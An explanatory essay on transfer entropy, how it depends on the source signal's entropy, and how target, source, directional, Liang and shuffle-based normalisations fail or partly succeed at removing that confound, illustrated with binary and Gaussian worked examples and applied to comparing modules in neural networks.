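# Normalised transfer entropy and the source-entropy confound in neural networks

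## What transfer entropy measures

Transfer entropy is a statistic from information theory that measures how much the past of one signal, the source, improves the prediction of another signal's next state, beyond what that second signal's own past provides. The second signal is called the target. Neuroscientists apply the measure to recordings from pairs of brain regions, physicists to oscillators that influence one another, and machine-learning researchers to neural networks. In a neural network, the signals are activations, the numbers that the network's units output when it processes an input. The source and target are modules, parts of the network that the analyst treats as a whole, such as a layer or a recurrent block (one that feeds its output back into itself).

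Suppose the transfer entropy between modules of a trained network, computed from their recorded activations, is 0.2 bits per step from A to B and 0.1 from C to D. These two numbers alone do not show that A drives B more strongly than C drives D. Causal readings of transfer entropy are nevertheless easy to find in print. For instance, *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) computed transfer entropy between components of a classifier during training and presented the values as a way to monitor causal relations.

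### Entropy, with coins

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable takes its states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a two-headed coin has zero. Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base two and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

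Activations are continuous, so they need differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral over a probability density. Sepúveda Fontaine and Amigó (2025), in *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, point out that differential entropy can be negative. It also depends on the unit of measurement. A value spread evenly over half a unit has a differential entropy of −1 bit, which becomes 0 if the unit is halved. Transfer entropy does not depend on the unit, because it is a difference between two entropies of the same variable and a change of unit shifts both equally.

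Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Say a friend flips a fair coin out of sight and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Anyone who hears the report still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, down from 1 bit. This reduction of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between the report and the coin.

Conditional mutual information is the same kind of reduction for someone who already knows a third thing, Z:

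I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, X)

Suppose two fair coins, X and Z, are flipped, and Y records whether they landed differently. X alone gives no information about Y, but once Z is known, X determines Y, so the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is one bit. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses coins combined in this way to show that conditioning on Z can add information that X carries about Y only together with Z. Conditioning can also remove information that X and Z both carry about Y, so it is not the same as subtracting Z's influence.

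### Schreiber's definition

In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced the measure and its name. In terms of conditional entropies it reads

T(X→Y) = H(next Y | past Y) − H(next Y | past Y, past X)

The first term is the uncertainty about the target's next state for an observer who has watched only the target. The second is the uncertainty for an observer who has watched the source as well. Schreiber's own formula averages the logarithm of a ratio between two transition probabilities, one that includes the source's past and one that leaves it out, and it comes to the same thing. So transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, with the target's past in the role of Z. (The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), protests that it is therefore "not an entropy but an information".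 The name has stuck anyway.)

If the source is a fair coin flipped at every step, and the target copies each flip one step later, the transfer entropy from source to target is 1 bit per step. The transfer entropy from target to source is zero, because past flips do not help predict new ones.

Transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past because two signals can share information without exchanging any, if they have a common history or receive a common input. This was Schreiber's objection to a simpler measure already in use, the mutual information between the source now and the target a step later. If two lamps both blink on, off, on, off, either lamp predicts the other perfectly and the time-lagged mutual information is 1 bit, even though each lamp's own past already determines its next state. Schreiber found the same situation in a simulation of 100 simple equations in a row, each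 taking input from its neighbour on one side. At one coupling strength, the whole row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps, and mutual information was 1 bit while transfer entropy was zero. At every other strength in that simulation, transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with zero.

Because transfer entropy conditions on the target's past, it can credit the source with information that only the two pasts together provide. In the two-coin example, the source is a fair coin, and the target's next state records whether the source and the target now differ. Transfer entropy assigns 1 bit to the source, though the source's past alone predicts nothing about the target. James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy is a sound measure of reduced uncertainty but not of something flowing from one place to another. That seems right, and it makes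 the word "transfer" slightly misleading.

### From the formula to a number

"Past" in the formula has to mean a finite number of earlier values, called the history length, which the analyst chooses separately for source and target. The choice can change the result a great deal. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) measured the transfer entropy from a cell to its neighbour in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update by a fixed rule from their own state and their two neighbours' states. They also conditioned on the target's other neighbour. For the same rule, the average was 0.521 bits with a target history of one step and 0.193 bits with sixteen steps.

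Too short a target history can even produce transfer in a direction where no coupling exists, as Wollstadt, Sellers and colleagues (2017) explain in *Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects*. Suppose X influences Y, and X also depends on its own distant past. Y then holds a copy of that distant past. If an analyst tests the reverse direction with a history of X too short to reach back that far, Y will appear to predict X. For the paper's ferret recordings, a formal criterion selected a history of 15 samples, considerably more than earlier studies had commonly used.

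The probabilities have to be estimated from data, and the oldest method is counting. The analyst divides each signal's range into bins, counts how often each combination of bins occurs, and treats the frequencies as probabilities. *InfantConnect* (2026), a software package for infant brain recordings, uses four bins and a lag of one step in its documented example settings. Counting becomes unreliable with longer histories because the possible combinations far outnumber the observations. With twelve bins and the histories that the ferret data required, Wollstadt and colleagues had between 12¹⁴ and 12³¹ possible combinations, but only about half a million observations per recording.

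Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced the KSG method in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It uses distances between data points instead of bins. For each point, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space of all the variables, then counts how many points lie within that distance on each variable separately. Lower counts indicate stronger dependence. The resolution is automatically finer where data are plentiful. Other researchers have since extended the method to transfer entropy.

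Either method may return a nonzero value when there is no link, so analysts use a surrogate test. They scramble the link between source and target many times, keeping the other statistics of the data as intact as possible, and check how often the scrambled data give a value as large as the measured one. Wollstadt and colleagues made 500 such surrogates by shuffling segments of the target recording, each just under five seconds long. *Synchronization, Collective Oscillations, and Information Flow in Duplex Networks* (2026), a study of oscillators, paired KSG estimates with a one-sided test at p < 0.05, and *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes surrogate tests in its minimum standard for reporting. A significant result is evidence that transfer is above zero, but it has no bearing on whether 0.2 bits means a stronger connection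 than 0.1. A and C could therefore both pass the test without making the researcher's conclusion any safer.

### The Granger equivalence

Granger causality, an older measure from econometrics, compares two linear predictions of the target, one from the target's own past and one from its own past plus the source's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first prediction's error variance to the second's. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that when all the variables are jointly Gaussian, Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy, with both in nats. For example, if adding the source's past halves the error variance, the transfer entropy is half a bit.

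For Gaussian signals, transfer entropy is equivalent to measuring how much a linear forecast improves. For other signals, it can also detect dependence that a linear forecast misses, which is the usual reason for preferring it. Lizier and Prokopenko suspect that the word "causality" in "Granger causality", the name of the linear measure, helped people to confuse information transfer with causal effect.

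### Prediction, coupling and drive

Someone who reports a transfer entropy may be asking whether the source helps to predict the target, how strong the coupling between them is, or whether the source drives the target. Coupling here means the rule by which the target's next state depends on the source's state, whatever the frequency of each source state. Drive is a causal relation: setting the source to another value changes what the target does. Transfer entropy answers the question about prediction. How far it bears on coupling and drive depends on the system, and a simple linear one shows why. Let the target follow

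Y(t+1) = a·Y(t) + c·X(t) + noise

The coupling is the coefficient c. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derived what transfer entropy comes to in such a system when the signals are Gaussian and the target's history is one step long:

T(X→Y) = ½ log₂ [1 + c² · Var(X) · (1 − ρ²) / σ²]

Var(X) is the variance of the source, σ² the variance of the noise in the target, and ρ the correlation between source and target at the same moment. Transfer entropy depends on these three quantities as well as the coupling, and changing any of the four changes the result. If the source takes independent values at each step with a variance of 1, the coupling is 1, and the target has no memory (a = 0), then ρ is zero. With a noise variance of 1, transfer entropy is half a bit. Reducing the noise variance to a third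 raises it to one bit. The researcher with the four modules would see transfer entropy double and might report a stronger drive, though only the target's noise has changed.

Transfer entropy tracks coupling strength under favourable conditions. In *Transfer Entropy as a Measure of Brain Connectivity*, Ursino, Ricci and Magosso (2020) simulated connected brain regions and found that transfer entropy could reliably estimate connection strength if the simulated neurons stayed in the linear part of their range and the recordings lasted more than ten seconds. Few people who analyse a trained network will know whether comparable conditions hold for its modules.

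Transfer entropy is even further from measuring how strongly X drives Y. In the linear system above, raising X by one unit raises the next Y by c, whatever the correlation ρ is. But transfer entropy shrinks towards zero as ρ approaches 1 or −1, because X then adds little information about the next Y beyond what Y's past already gives. Cattafesta and colleagues measured this gap in resting-state brain scans from ten people. The Granger measure was 39.4% lower than their response measure when they conditioned on the target region alone, and 73.0% lower when they also conditioned on all the other regions. They computed the response measure from a linear model fitted to the same scans, without intervening on the brains, so the percentages compare two statistics and don't show how much one region drives another.

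Lizier and Prokopenko distinguish between how much knowing the source's state helps to predict the target and how much changing the source's state would alter the target. In the background regions of their cellular automaton, each cell cycles through a fixed pattern, so its own past predicts it almost completely and transfer entropy is close to zero. Yet the pattern exists only because neighbouring cells keep acting on one another, and changing one cell would change its neighbour.

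Transfer entropy from one signal to another does not prove that the first causes the second. In Schreiber's 2000 paper, recordings from a sleeping patient with apnoea showed larger transfer entropy from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate, but Schreiber noted that both might be responding to a common external trigger. Barnett and colleagues state that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences identifies its physical causes unambiguously. *InfantConnect* gives a similar warning about Granger causality and transfer entropy between pairs of signals.

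Other researchers define causation in terms of prediction. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) says that X exerts a causal influence on Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y, on the grounds that experimenters often cannot intervene on a brain. This definition is legitimate as long as everyone remembers that it is a convention. The systematic review *A comprehensive analysis of brain network complexity in task-based fMRI using entropy* overlooks this when it says that transfer entropy can identify how activity in one region drives changes in another, and that it "specifically captures causality". The justification about intervention is also weaker for artificial networks, because a researcher can usually overwrite a module's activations and run the network again.

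The remaining factor is the variance of the source, which for a Gaussian signal fixes its entropy. A source whose states vary little has little information to transfer, so transfer entropy can fall while the coupling stays the same. Mistaking this fall for weaker coupling is the error caused by the source-entropy confound, which normalised versions of the measure try to remove by dividing by an entropy. In a series of anaesthesia studies, researchers had found less transfer between distant brain areas and inferred that the drug disconnected them. Wollstadt and colleagues objected that the areas may instead have had less information to transfer.

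## How transfer entropy depends on the source's entropy

Wollstadt and colleagues' objection to the anaesthesia studies relies on the fact that transfer entropy cannot exceed the entropy of the source's past. This limit follows in a few lines from the definition of transfer entropy, and the same argument gives a second limit that depends on the target.

### Two ceilings

Mutual information is symmetric, so the source's past reduces uncertainty about the target's next state by exactly as much as the target's next state reduces uncertainty about the source's past. This remains true when the target's past is already known. Schreiber's definition can therefore be rewritten in terms of the source's past:

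T(X→Y) = H(past X | past Y) − H(past X | past Y, next Y)

If the signals take discrete states, as coins do, no entropy in either form can be negative. Dropping the subtracted term can then only make the right-hand side larger, which gives one ceiling from the original definition and another from the rewritten form:

T(X→Y) ≤ H(next Y | past Y), the target ceiling

T(X→Y) ≤ H(past X | past Y), the source ceiling

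Wollstadt and colleagues also bound transfer entropy by H(past X), the unconditional entropy of the source's past states, because knowing the target's past cannot increase the average uncertainty about the source. This limit is looser but easier to interpret.

Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, worked out when transfer entropy reaches the target ceiling. It does so when the two pasts together leave no doubt about the target's next state. A target that copies a fair coin without error reaches both ceilings, at 1 bit. At the other extreme, transfer entropy is zero if the target's past already determines the source's past. (Kirkley presents this as the only way to get zero, but a source with no influence on the target also has a true transfer entropy of zero.)

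### Sources with little to send

Transfer entropy can be zero even when the source has high entropy. Suppose the source repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 and the target copies it one step later. The source spends half its time in each state, so a single state has an entropy of 1 bit. With a target history of one step, transfer entropy is also 1 bit, because the target's current state doesn't help predict its next state, but the source's current state determines it. With a history of two steps, the target's own past determines its next state, so transfer entropy is zero even though the target still copies the source.

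For long histories, the relevant quantity is the entropy rate, which is the uncertainty about a signal's next state that remains once its whole past is known. In 1973 Marko proposed, without a proof, that the sum of the transfer entropies in the two directions between two signals cannot exceed the smaller of their entropy rates. *Characterizing Multivariate Information Flows* (Hidaka, 2012) discusses this bound, which Hidaka extended to systems with any number of signals. The repeating source has an entropy rate of zero, so with complete histories the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. The bound assumes complete histories, so the 1 bit found with the short history doesn't contradict it.

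Most real signals are only partly predictable, so the loss is partial. In one example, Cattafesta and colleagues used a source that keeps 99% of its value from each step to the next, a coupling of 0.4, and noise with a variance of 0.01 in both signals. If the target has no memory of its own, their formula gives a transfer entropy of 0.51 bits with a target history of one step. A source with the same variance but independent values at each step would give 1.59 bits with the same coupling. The difference comes from the correlation ρ, which is 0.93 for the slowly changing source because the target's current value is a noisy copy of the source's previous value, and the source has hardly changed since.

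Conditioning on other signals can also remove information. Cattafesta and colleagues simulated a disturbance drifting down a row of eight cells, where each cell keeps 0.8 of its own value and takes 0.2 of its upstream neighbour's. They took the first cell as source and the fourth as target, and conditioned on all the others. At the time the disturbance typically arrives, the Granger measure was 36.6% below their response measure, because cells downstream of the source held delayed copies of the disturbance. They proved that conditioning on more signals can only widen this gap in linear systems where the analyst observes every variable.

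Runge, Heitzig and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength*, derived a similar effect for a source that feeds a third signal as well as the target. With all couplings and variances set to 1, their formula gives a transfer entropy of 0.203 nats from source to target, compared with 0.347 nats without the link to the third signal. They question why a measure of the coupling between two processes should depend on how one of them affects another process. Their objection to transfer entropy as a measure of coupling is fair, but the smaller value correctly measures what the source adds when the third signal is already known.

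### A binary source

The source-entropy confound is easiest to see with a source that has no memory at all, since predictability then plays no part. Let the source be 1 with probability p at each step, independently of everything before. The target copies the source's bit one step later but flips it 10% of the time. The target is then 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and its past is no help in predicting its next state. Transfer entropy is

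T = h(0.1 + 0.8p) − h(0.1)

where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The only thing that differs between the rows below is how often the source is 1.

| P(source = 1) | Source ceiling (bits) | Target ceiling (bits) | Transfer entropy (bits) | Rise in P(target = 1) on setting the source from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.680 | 0.211 | 0.8 |
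| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.494 | 0.025 | 0.8 |

Transfer entropy falls by a factor of about 21 from the top row to the bottom. In every row, setting the source to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that the target is 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, so the coupling and the effect of an intervention stay the same. Someone who saw only the transfer entropy column might conclude that the two modules had almost disconnected. The source's entropy falls by a factor of only about 12, so dividing transfer entropy by it would not give a constant value.

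Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, give a closely related example with ordinary mutual information. Their signal jumps between two states at a fixed rate, and they computed how much its starting state reveals about its state one time unit later. As they varied the probability of starting in the upper state from 0 to 1, the information rose from zero and fell back to zero, although the jump rate stayed the same. When they fixed that probability at one half and increased the jump rate instead, the information also fell. A drop in mutual information is therefore not enough to tell a weaker dependence from a more predictable input.

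Communication engineers separate the channel's properties from the source's by using capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can achieve. Capacity depends only on the channel, so in the binary model it is 0.531 bits whichever row describes the source's behaviour. However, Runge and colleagues point out that an analyst who only observes a system cannot choose its inputs, and so cannot measure capacity in isolation.

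### A Gaussian source

Activations are continuous, so a Gaussian model is closer to the case of a neural network. Take the linear system from before, with no memory in the target and a white source, meaning one whose values at different steps are independent. The correlation ρ is then zero, and the formula for transfer entropy, in nats, reduces to

T = ½ ln(1 + c² · Var(X) / σ²)

When the coupling c and the noise variance σ² are both 1, the transfer entropy is 0.805 nats for a source variance of 4, 0.347 nats for a variance of 1 and 0.112 nats for a variance of 0.25. In all three cases, raising the source by one unit raises the target's next value by one unit.

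The fraction in the formula is a signal-to-noise ratio, the variance that the source produces in the target divided by the variance of the noise there. Runge and colleagues compare the formula with the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a noisy channel in the same form. The formula contains the coupling and the source's standard deviation only as a product. A coupling of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 therefore gives 0.805 nats, and so does a coupling of 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Transfer entropy alone cannot distinguish these two cases, even with unlimited data.

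The same ambiguity appears in simulated neurons, which are far from Gaussian. *Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method* (2018) notes that a strongly coupled pair that fires rarely could have the same transfer entropy as a weakly coupled pair that fires often. It reports that transfer entropy grew roughly with the square of the coupling while the coupling was weak, and stopped growing once the coupling was so strong that the target fired after every source spike. The Gaussian formula has the same square law for weak signals, so weak couplings give very little transfer entropy. With unit variances, a coupling of 0.1 gives only 0.005 nats.

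Runge and colleagues propose momentary information transfer, which conditions on the inputs to both the target and the source, including the source's own past. For linear systems in which the source reaches the target by only one path, it has the same formula as above, but with the variance of the source's new, unpredictable part in place of its total variance. For the slow source of Cattafesta and colleagues, this gives 0.11 bits. The measure removes the influence of the source's memory, which helps when comparing couplings. The source-entropy confound remains, because a source with more new variation at each step still scores higher, as Runge and colleagues acknowledge.

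### Rescaling the source

In the Gaussian model, a source with a larger variance does not necessarily transfer more, because variance depends on the unit of measurement and transfer entropy does not. If the source is recorded in a unit one tenth the size, every value becomes ten times larger and the variance rises by a factor of 100. The coupling coefficient c falls to a tenth of its previous value, so c² · Var(X) stays the same, and so does transfer entropy. Similarly, multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten does not change the function a network computes.

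Raw variance alone therefore does not determine transfer entropy. A layer with a variance of 100 may transfer less information than a layer with a variance of 0.01, depending on how the next module weights its input and how much else affects that module. But if the activations grow while the weights applied to them stay the same, the signal reaching the target becomes larger relative to the noise, and transfer entropy rises.

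Barnett and colleagues note that information-theoretic quantities keep their values under general nonlinear transformations, not just changes of unit, though strictly the transformation must be reversible. Cubing a signal preserves its information, but squaring one that takes both positive and negative values does not. This invariance applies to the true value. An estimate made with fixed-width bins can still change when the source is rescaled, because more or fewer bins then cover its range.

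Multiplying the source by ten adds 2.30 nats to its differential entropy. The source ceiling fails for continuous signals because its derivation assumes that entropy is never negative. A Gaussian source with a variance of 0.05 has a differential entropy, and therefore a ceiling, of −0.08 nats. In the model above, with c and σ² at 1, it transfers 0.02 nats, which exceeds that ceiling. Wollstadt and colleagues do not restrict the bound to discrete signals, although part of their analysis uses differential entropy. The bound holds for their binned data. In the Gaussian model, the noise sets the practical limit on transfer entropy, which grows without bound as the noise variance approaches zero.

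### Entropy that the target does not use

The source's entropy limits how large transfer entropy can be, but doubling the source's entropy need not double the transfer entropy. For example, suppose a source holds ten independent fair bits, redrawn at every step, and the target copies only the first. The source's entropy is 10 bits and the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If the other nine bits become constant, the source's entropy falls to 1 bit and transfer entropy stays at 1 bit. If only the first bit becomes constant, the source still has 9 bits of entropy, but transfer entropy drops to zero. A layer with thousands of units may well resemble this source, because the next module need not respond to every direction in which the layer's activations vary.

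Ursino and colleagues simulated two brain regions connected by excitatory synapses of fixed strength and changed only the external input. Raising the average input to one region pushed its neurons towards their maximum firing rate. The entropy of that region's signal fell, and so did its transfer entropy to the other region. In most of these simulations, transfer entropy increased roughly linearly with source entropy.

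The one clear exception came when Ursino and colleagues made the external input to one region noisier. Its neurons saturated more often and the entropy of its signal fell, but its transfer entropy to the other region rose sharply. They take this as evidence that transfer entropy reflects the relative noise in the two regions as well as the strength of the connection. The Gaussian formula suggests a similar reading, although it does not strictly apply to saturating neurons. In another set of runs, they moved one region gradually from strong inhibition to strong excitation, again with fixed synapses. Transfer entropy was almost zero at first, rose to a maximum and then declined. It followed source entropy fairly closely, but the same source entropy could go with two different values of transfer entropy, one as transfer entropy rose and another as it fell.

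With limited data, entropy that the target ignores can raise the estimate. For two unrelated signals with C possible states each, N observations and histories of one step, Kirkley derived that the counting method gives an average of approximately C(C − 1)²/(2N) nats, although the true value is zero. In simulations with 25 states and 10,000 steps, the estimates for unrelated signals levelled off at about a fifth to a quarter of the target ceiling. One factor of C − 1 comes from the number of source states, so a source with more states gets a higher estimate even without coupling. Kirkley's version of the measure corrects for this by including the information needed to describe the table of counts. A negative result then means that using the source's past adds more information to the description than it saves.

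### When the dependence is a fault

Transfer entropy is still a correct measure of the information sent. A fire alarm wired to a sprinkler system sends very little information on an average day, because it is almost always silent. A value near zero correctly measures how much the sprinklers' behaviour that day depends on the alarm's signal, but it doesn't show that the wiring is faulty. Likewise, in the binary model, a source that is nearly always 0 does send only 0.025 bits per step, but that value is misleading as a description of the copying rule.

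Wollstadt and colleagues extend their warning about the anaesthesia studies to any comparison of transfer entropy between experimental conditions. This would include comparisons between layers or stages of training.

Even a measure of causal effect may reasonably depend on how much the source varies. The response measure of Cattafesta and colleagues, c² · Var(X) / σ², describes how far a typical fluctuation of the source moves the target, relative to the noise. A researcher who wants to know which module affects another most on ordinary inputs may want this measure. To find out whether training has changed the connection itself, it is better to measure the effect of a change of fixed size, which doesn't depend on the source's variance.

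Transfer entropy can also fall because the source affects the target less, as the anaesthesia researchers assumed. Suppose transfer entropy in the binary model drops from 0.531 to 0.211 bits. The source may have gone from being 1 half the time to being 1 a tenth of the time, with the error rate still at 10%. Or the source may have stayed a fair coin while the error rate rose to about 24%, in which case switching the source from 0 to 1 changes the target's probability of being 1 by 0.53 instead of 0.8. Measuring the source's entropy distinguishes the two cases, because it falls to 0.469 bits in the first and stays at 1 bit in the second. If both the source and the error rate have changed, the analyst has to work out how much of the fall each caused.

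## The normalisation schemes and what each one corrects

Most normalisations divide transfer entropy by a second quantity computed from the same data, usually an entropy. The binary model is a convenient test of them because its three sources have the same coupling to the target but take the value 1 in different fractions of all steps (a half, a tenth and a hundredth). A scheme that removed the source-entropy confound would give the same value for all three.

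### Dividing by the target's entropy

In its simplest form, target-normalised transfer entropy is

T(X→Y) / H(next Y)

Dividing transfer entropy by the target's entropy gives the share of the target's total uncertainty that the source's past removes beyond what the target's own past removes. *Self-organization of in vitro neuronal assemblies drives to complex network topology* weights the connections between cultured neurons by this share to remove the influence of firing rate.

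The commoner denominator is the target ceiling, the uncertainty that the target's own past leaves:

T(X→Y) / H(next Y | past Y)

Kirkley divides by a ceiling because this keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. In *Do News and Social Media Tell the Same Story?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this ratio to daily sentiment scores for US technology companies and interpreted it as the intensity of the transfer from one company to another.

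The two denominators can give very different answers. Suppose a lamp changes state whenever someone presses a button, which happens at random in one step out of ten. The lamp is on half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit, but once its current state is known, only 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain about its next state. A record of the button presses removes all of that uncertainty. Transfer entropy is therefore 0.469 bits, which is 47% of the lamp's total entropy and 100% of the entropy left after accounting for its own past. The second ratio is 1 because the button record and the lamp's past together predict the lamp perfectly. Wu and colleagues add that a ratio of 1 means the source can perfectly predict the target, but in this example the button record alone doesn't show whether the lamp is on.

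Both denominators describe the target, which is why neither removes the confound. Let R be the uncertainty about the target's next state that remains for someone who knows both pasts. By Schreiber's definition, H(next Y | past Y) is the sum of transfer entropy and R, so the commoner ratio is

T / (T + R)

If R stays the same, this ratio rises and falls with T, so it also falls when the source loses entropy and sends less. In the binary model, R is 0.469 bits for all three sources, and the ratios are 0.531, 0.310 and 0.050. Dividing by the target's total entropy gives the same values here because the target has no memory. The division reduces the gap between the first source and the last from a factor of about 21 to about 11. It cannot shrink the gap by more than a factor of about 2.1, however rare the source, because the target's entropy never falls below its 0.469 bits of noise.

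A target without noise is an exception. The lamp's ratio is 1 whether someone presses the button once in ten steps or once in a hundred. But if a second person starts pressing another button on the same lamp, also in one step out of ten, the first button's ratio drops from 1 to 0.31, even though its wiring hasn't changed.

The division corrects for differences between targets. If a target's remaining uncertainty is 0.4 bits, a transfer of 0.2 bits is half of it; if the remaining uncertainty is 2 bits, the same transfer is a tenth. For the cultured neurons, the denominator therefore adjusts for how often the receiving neuron fires. It adjusts for the sending neuron's rate only indirectly and, judging by the binary model, not by much.

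*The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19* divides by the target ceiling for another reason, to make several input signals comparable as predictors of one output. The division cannot change the inputs' ranking or the ratio between any two of them, because they all have the same target and therefore the same denominator.

### Dividing by the source's entropy

Source-normalised transfer entropy is

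T(X→Y) / H(past X)

and it gives the share of the source's information that reaches the target as something new. It seems the natural remedy, since the source's entropy is the cause of the trouble. *Linear and nonlinear causality in financial markets* (2023) comes part of the way: its denominator is the geometric mean of two joint entropies, one for two successive values of the target and one for two successive values of the source, by analogy with the way correlation rescales covariance. The table applies these denominators to the binary model.

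| P(source = 1) | Transfer entropy (bits) | Target-normalised | Source-normalised | Geometric mean of both signals' joint entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.266 |
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.310 | 0.450 | 0.187 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.308 | 0.062 |

The source-normalised values vary least, but they still fall by more than 40% while the coupling stays the same. When 1s are rare, transfer entropy is roughly proportional to how often they occur, but the source's entropy shrinks more slowly, so the ratio keeps falling as 1s become rarer. It is 0.22 when the source is 1 at one step in a thousand. Normalising by the geometric mean also gives a perfect copy of a fair coin a score of only 0.5, because the joint entropies in the mean cover two steps and transfer entropy covers one.

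Source normalisation can also create a difference between two recordings that have the same transfer entropy. For the ten-bit source, of which the target copies only one bit, the source-normalised value is 0.1. If the nine ignored bits become constant, the value rises to 1, although the target still receives the same information. Target-normalised transfer entropy is 1 in both cases, which is the better answer here. Dividing by the source's entropy in effect treats all of it as usable by the target.

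An analyst might instead try to equalise the entropies before computing transfer entropy, by sorting each signal into bins that hold equal numbers of observations. With three such bins, every source has a single-step entropy of 1.58 bits. This doesn't remove the confound either. Gaussian sources with variances of 4 and 0.25 look identical after binning, but the higher-variance source still produces larger movements in the target relative to the noise, so its transfer entropy is higher.

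### Comparing the two directions

Some researchers only want to know which of two signals sends more to the other. They can compute

D = [T(X→Y) − T(Y→X)] / [T(X→Y) + T(Y→X)]

which runs from −1 to 1. Half of this ratio runs from −0.5 to 0.5. *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation* reports values on that scale for phase transfer entropy, a variant that uses the phases of oscillations, between the human hippocampus and neocortex.

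In the binary model, D is 1 for all three sources because nothing passes from target to source. D is 1 for any one-way link, however weak, and would still be 1 here if the target made errors 40% of the time. We therefore can't infer anything about coupling from its constancy across the sources.

With links in both directions, the confound returns. Let two signals influence each other with the same coupling of 0.1 and have no other memory:

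X(t+1) = 0.1·Y(t) + noise with a variance of 4

Y(t+1) = 0.1·X(t) + noise with a variance of 1

With histories of one step, transfer entropy is 0.0197 nats from X to Y and 0.0013 nats from Y to X, so D is 0.88 and X appears to dominate even though the couplings are equal. Transfer from X to Y is larger because X varies more, and transfer from Y to X is smaller because X's own noise masks Y's influence. D cancels any factor common to both directions, but the two signals' entropies affect each direction differently.

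### Liang's normaliser

Liang (2019), in *Normalizing the causality between time series*, objects to putting both directions on the same scale. Two information flows of equal size can differ in importance to the signals that receive them, so each direction needs its own denominator.

Liang's normaliser belongs to a different measure, the Liang–Kleeman information flow, and cannot simply be swapped into the ratios above. That flow is the rate at which the source changes the target's entropy. It is positive if the source makes the target more uncertain and negative if it makes the target less so, whereas the true transfer entropy is never negative. Liang splits the change in the target's entropy into the flow F from the source, a contribution S from the target's own dynamics, and a contribution W from noise. The normaliser and the relative flow are

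Z = |F| + |S| + |W|

τ = F / Z

Liang considered two simpler denominators and rejected them. The first, the information that a signal transfers to itself, can be zero, as it is in the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system. The second, the total change in the target's entropy, can be smaller than the flow because positive and negative contributions cancel, and the relative flow would then exceed 100%. Adding up the absolute values of the contributions avoids both problems. The resulting τ measures how much the source matters to the target's entropy compared with everything else that affects it.

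All three terms concern the target's entropy, so one would expect τ to depend on the source's variance, and Liang's formulas for linear systems confirm that it does. In such a system, F is the coupling times the covariance of the two signals, divided by the target's variance. If the statistics do not change over time, neither does the target's entropy, so F, S and W add up to zero. If the two signals each decay at a rate of 1, with a coupling of 1 from source to target and noise in the target with a variance of 1 per unit of time, then S is −1, F and W add up to 1, and Z is 2 regardless of the source. F is v/(v + 1), where v is the source's variance, and dividing by Z only halves it. As a result, τ is 0.25 when v is 1 and 0.10 when v is 0.25.

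*Normalized multivariate time series causality analysis and causal graph reconstruction* (Liang, 2021) extends the flow measure to any number of signals and again includes a normalised version.

### Subtracting the shuffled mean

Several schemes instead correct the positive values that counting tends to give for unrelated signals. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) attributes these values to biases in estimating the two conditional entropies in Schreiber's definition, which do not cancel. The second entropy conditions on more variables, so the same data are spread more thinly over the possible combinations and its estimate has a different bias.

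Gourévitch and Eggermont (2007), in *Evaluating information transfer between auditory cortical neurons*, introduced a normalisation that takes account of this. Rowan, Neymotin and Lytton (2014), in *Electrostimulation to reduce synaptic scaling driven progression of Alzheimer's disease*, give the formula as

[T(X→Y) − mean of T(shuffled X→Y)] / H(next Y | past Y)

The mean is taken over many shuffles of the source. *Connectivity Analysis Using Functional Brain Networks to Evaluate Cognitive Activity*, which used scalp recordings, gives the same formula. The numerator is also used on its own, as effective transfer entropy. The COVID-19 study credits this to Marschinski and Kantz and computes it with 500 shuffles.

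*Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes* derives an equivalent numerator differently. Its estimator subtracts the target's uncertainty given the real source past from its uncertainty given a shuffled source past. Both terms condition on the same number of variables, so they have similar biases. The result matches the subtraction above because H(next Y | past Y) appears in both the measured and the shuffled transfer entropy and cancels.

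Shuffling changes the order of the source's values but not how often each value occurs, so the shuffled source has the same single-step entropy as the real one. Subtracting the shuffled mean therefore doesn't correct for differences in entropy between sources. With long recordings the shuffled mean approaches zero, and the Gourévitch–Eggermont values for the three binary sources are again 0.531, 0.310 and 0.050.

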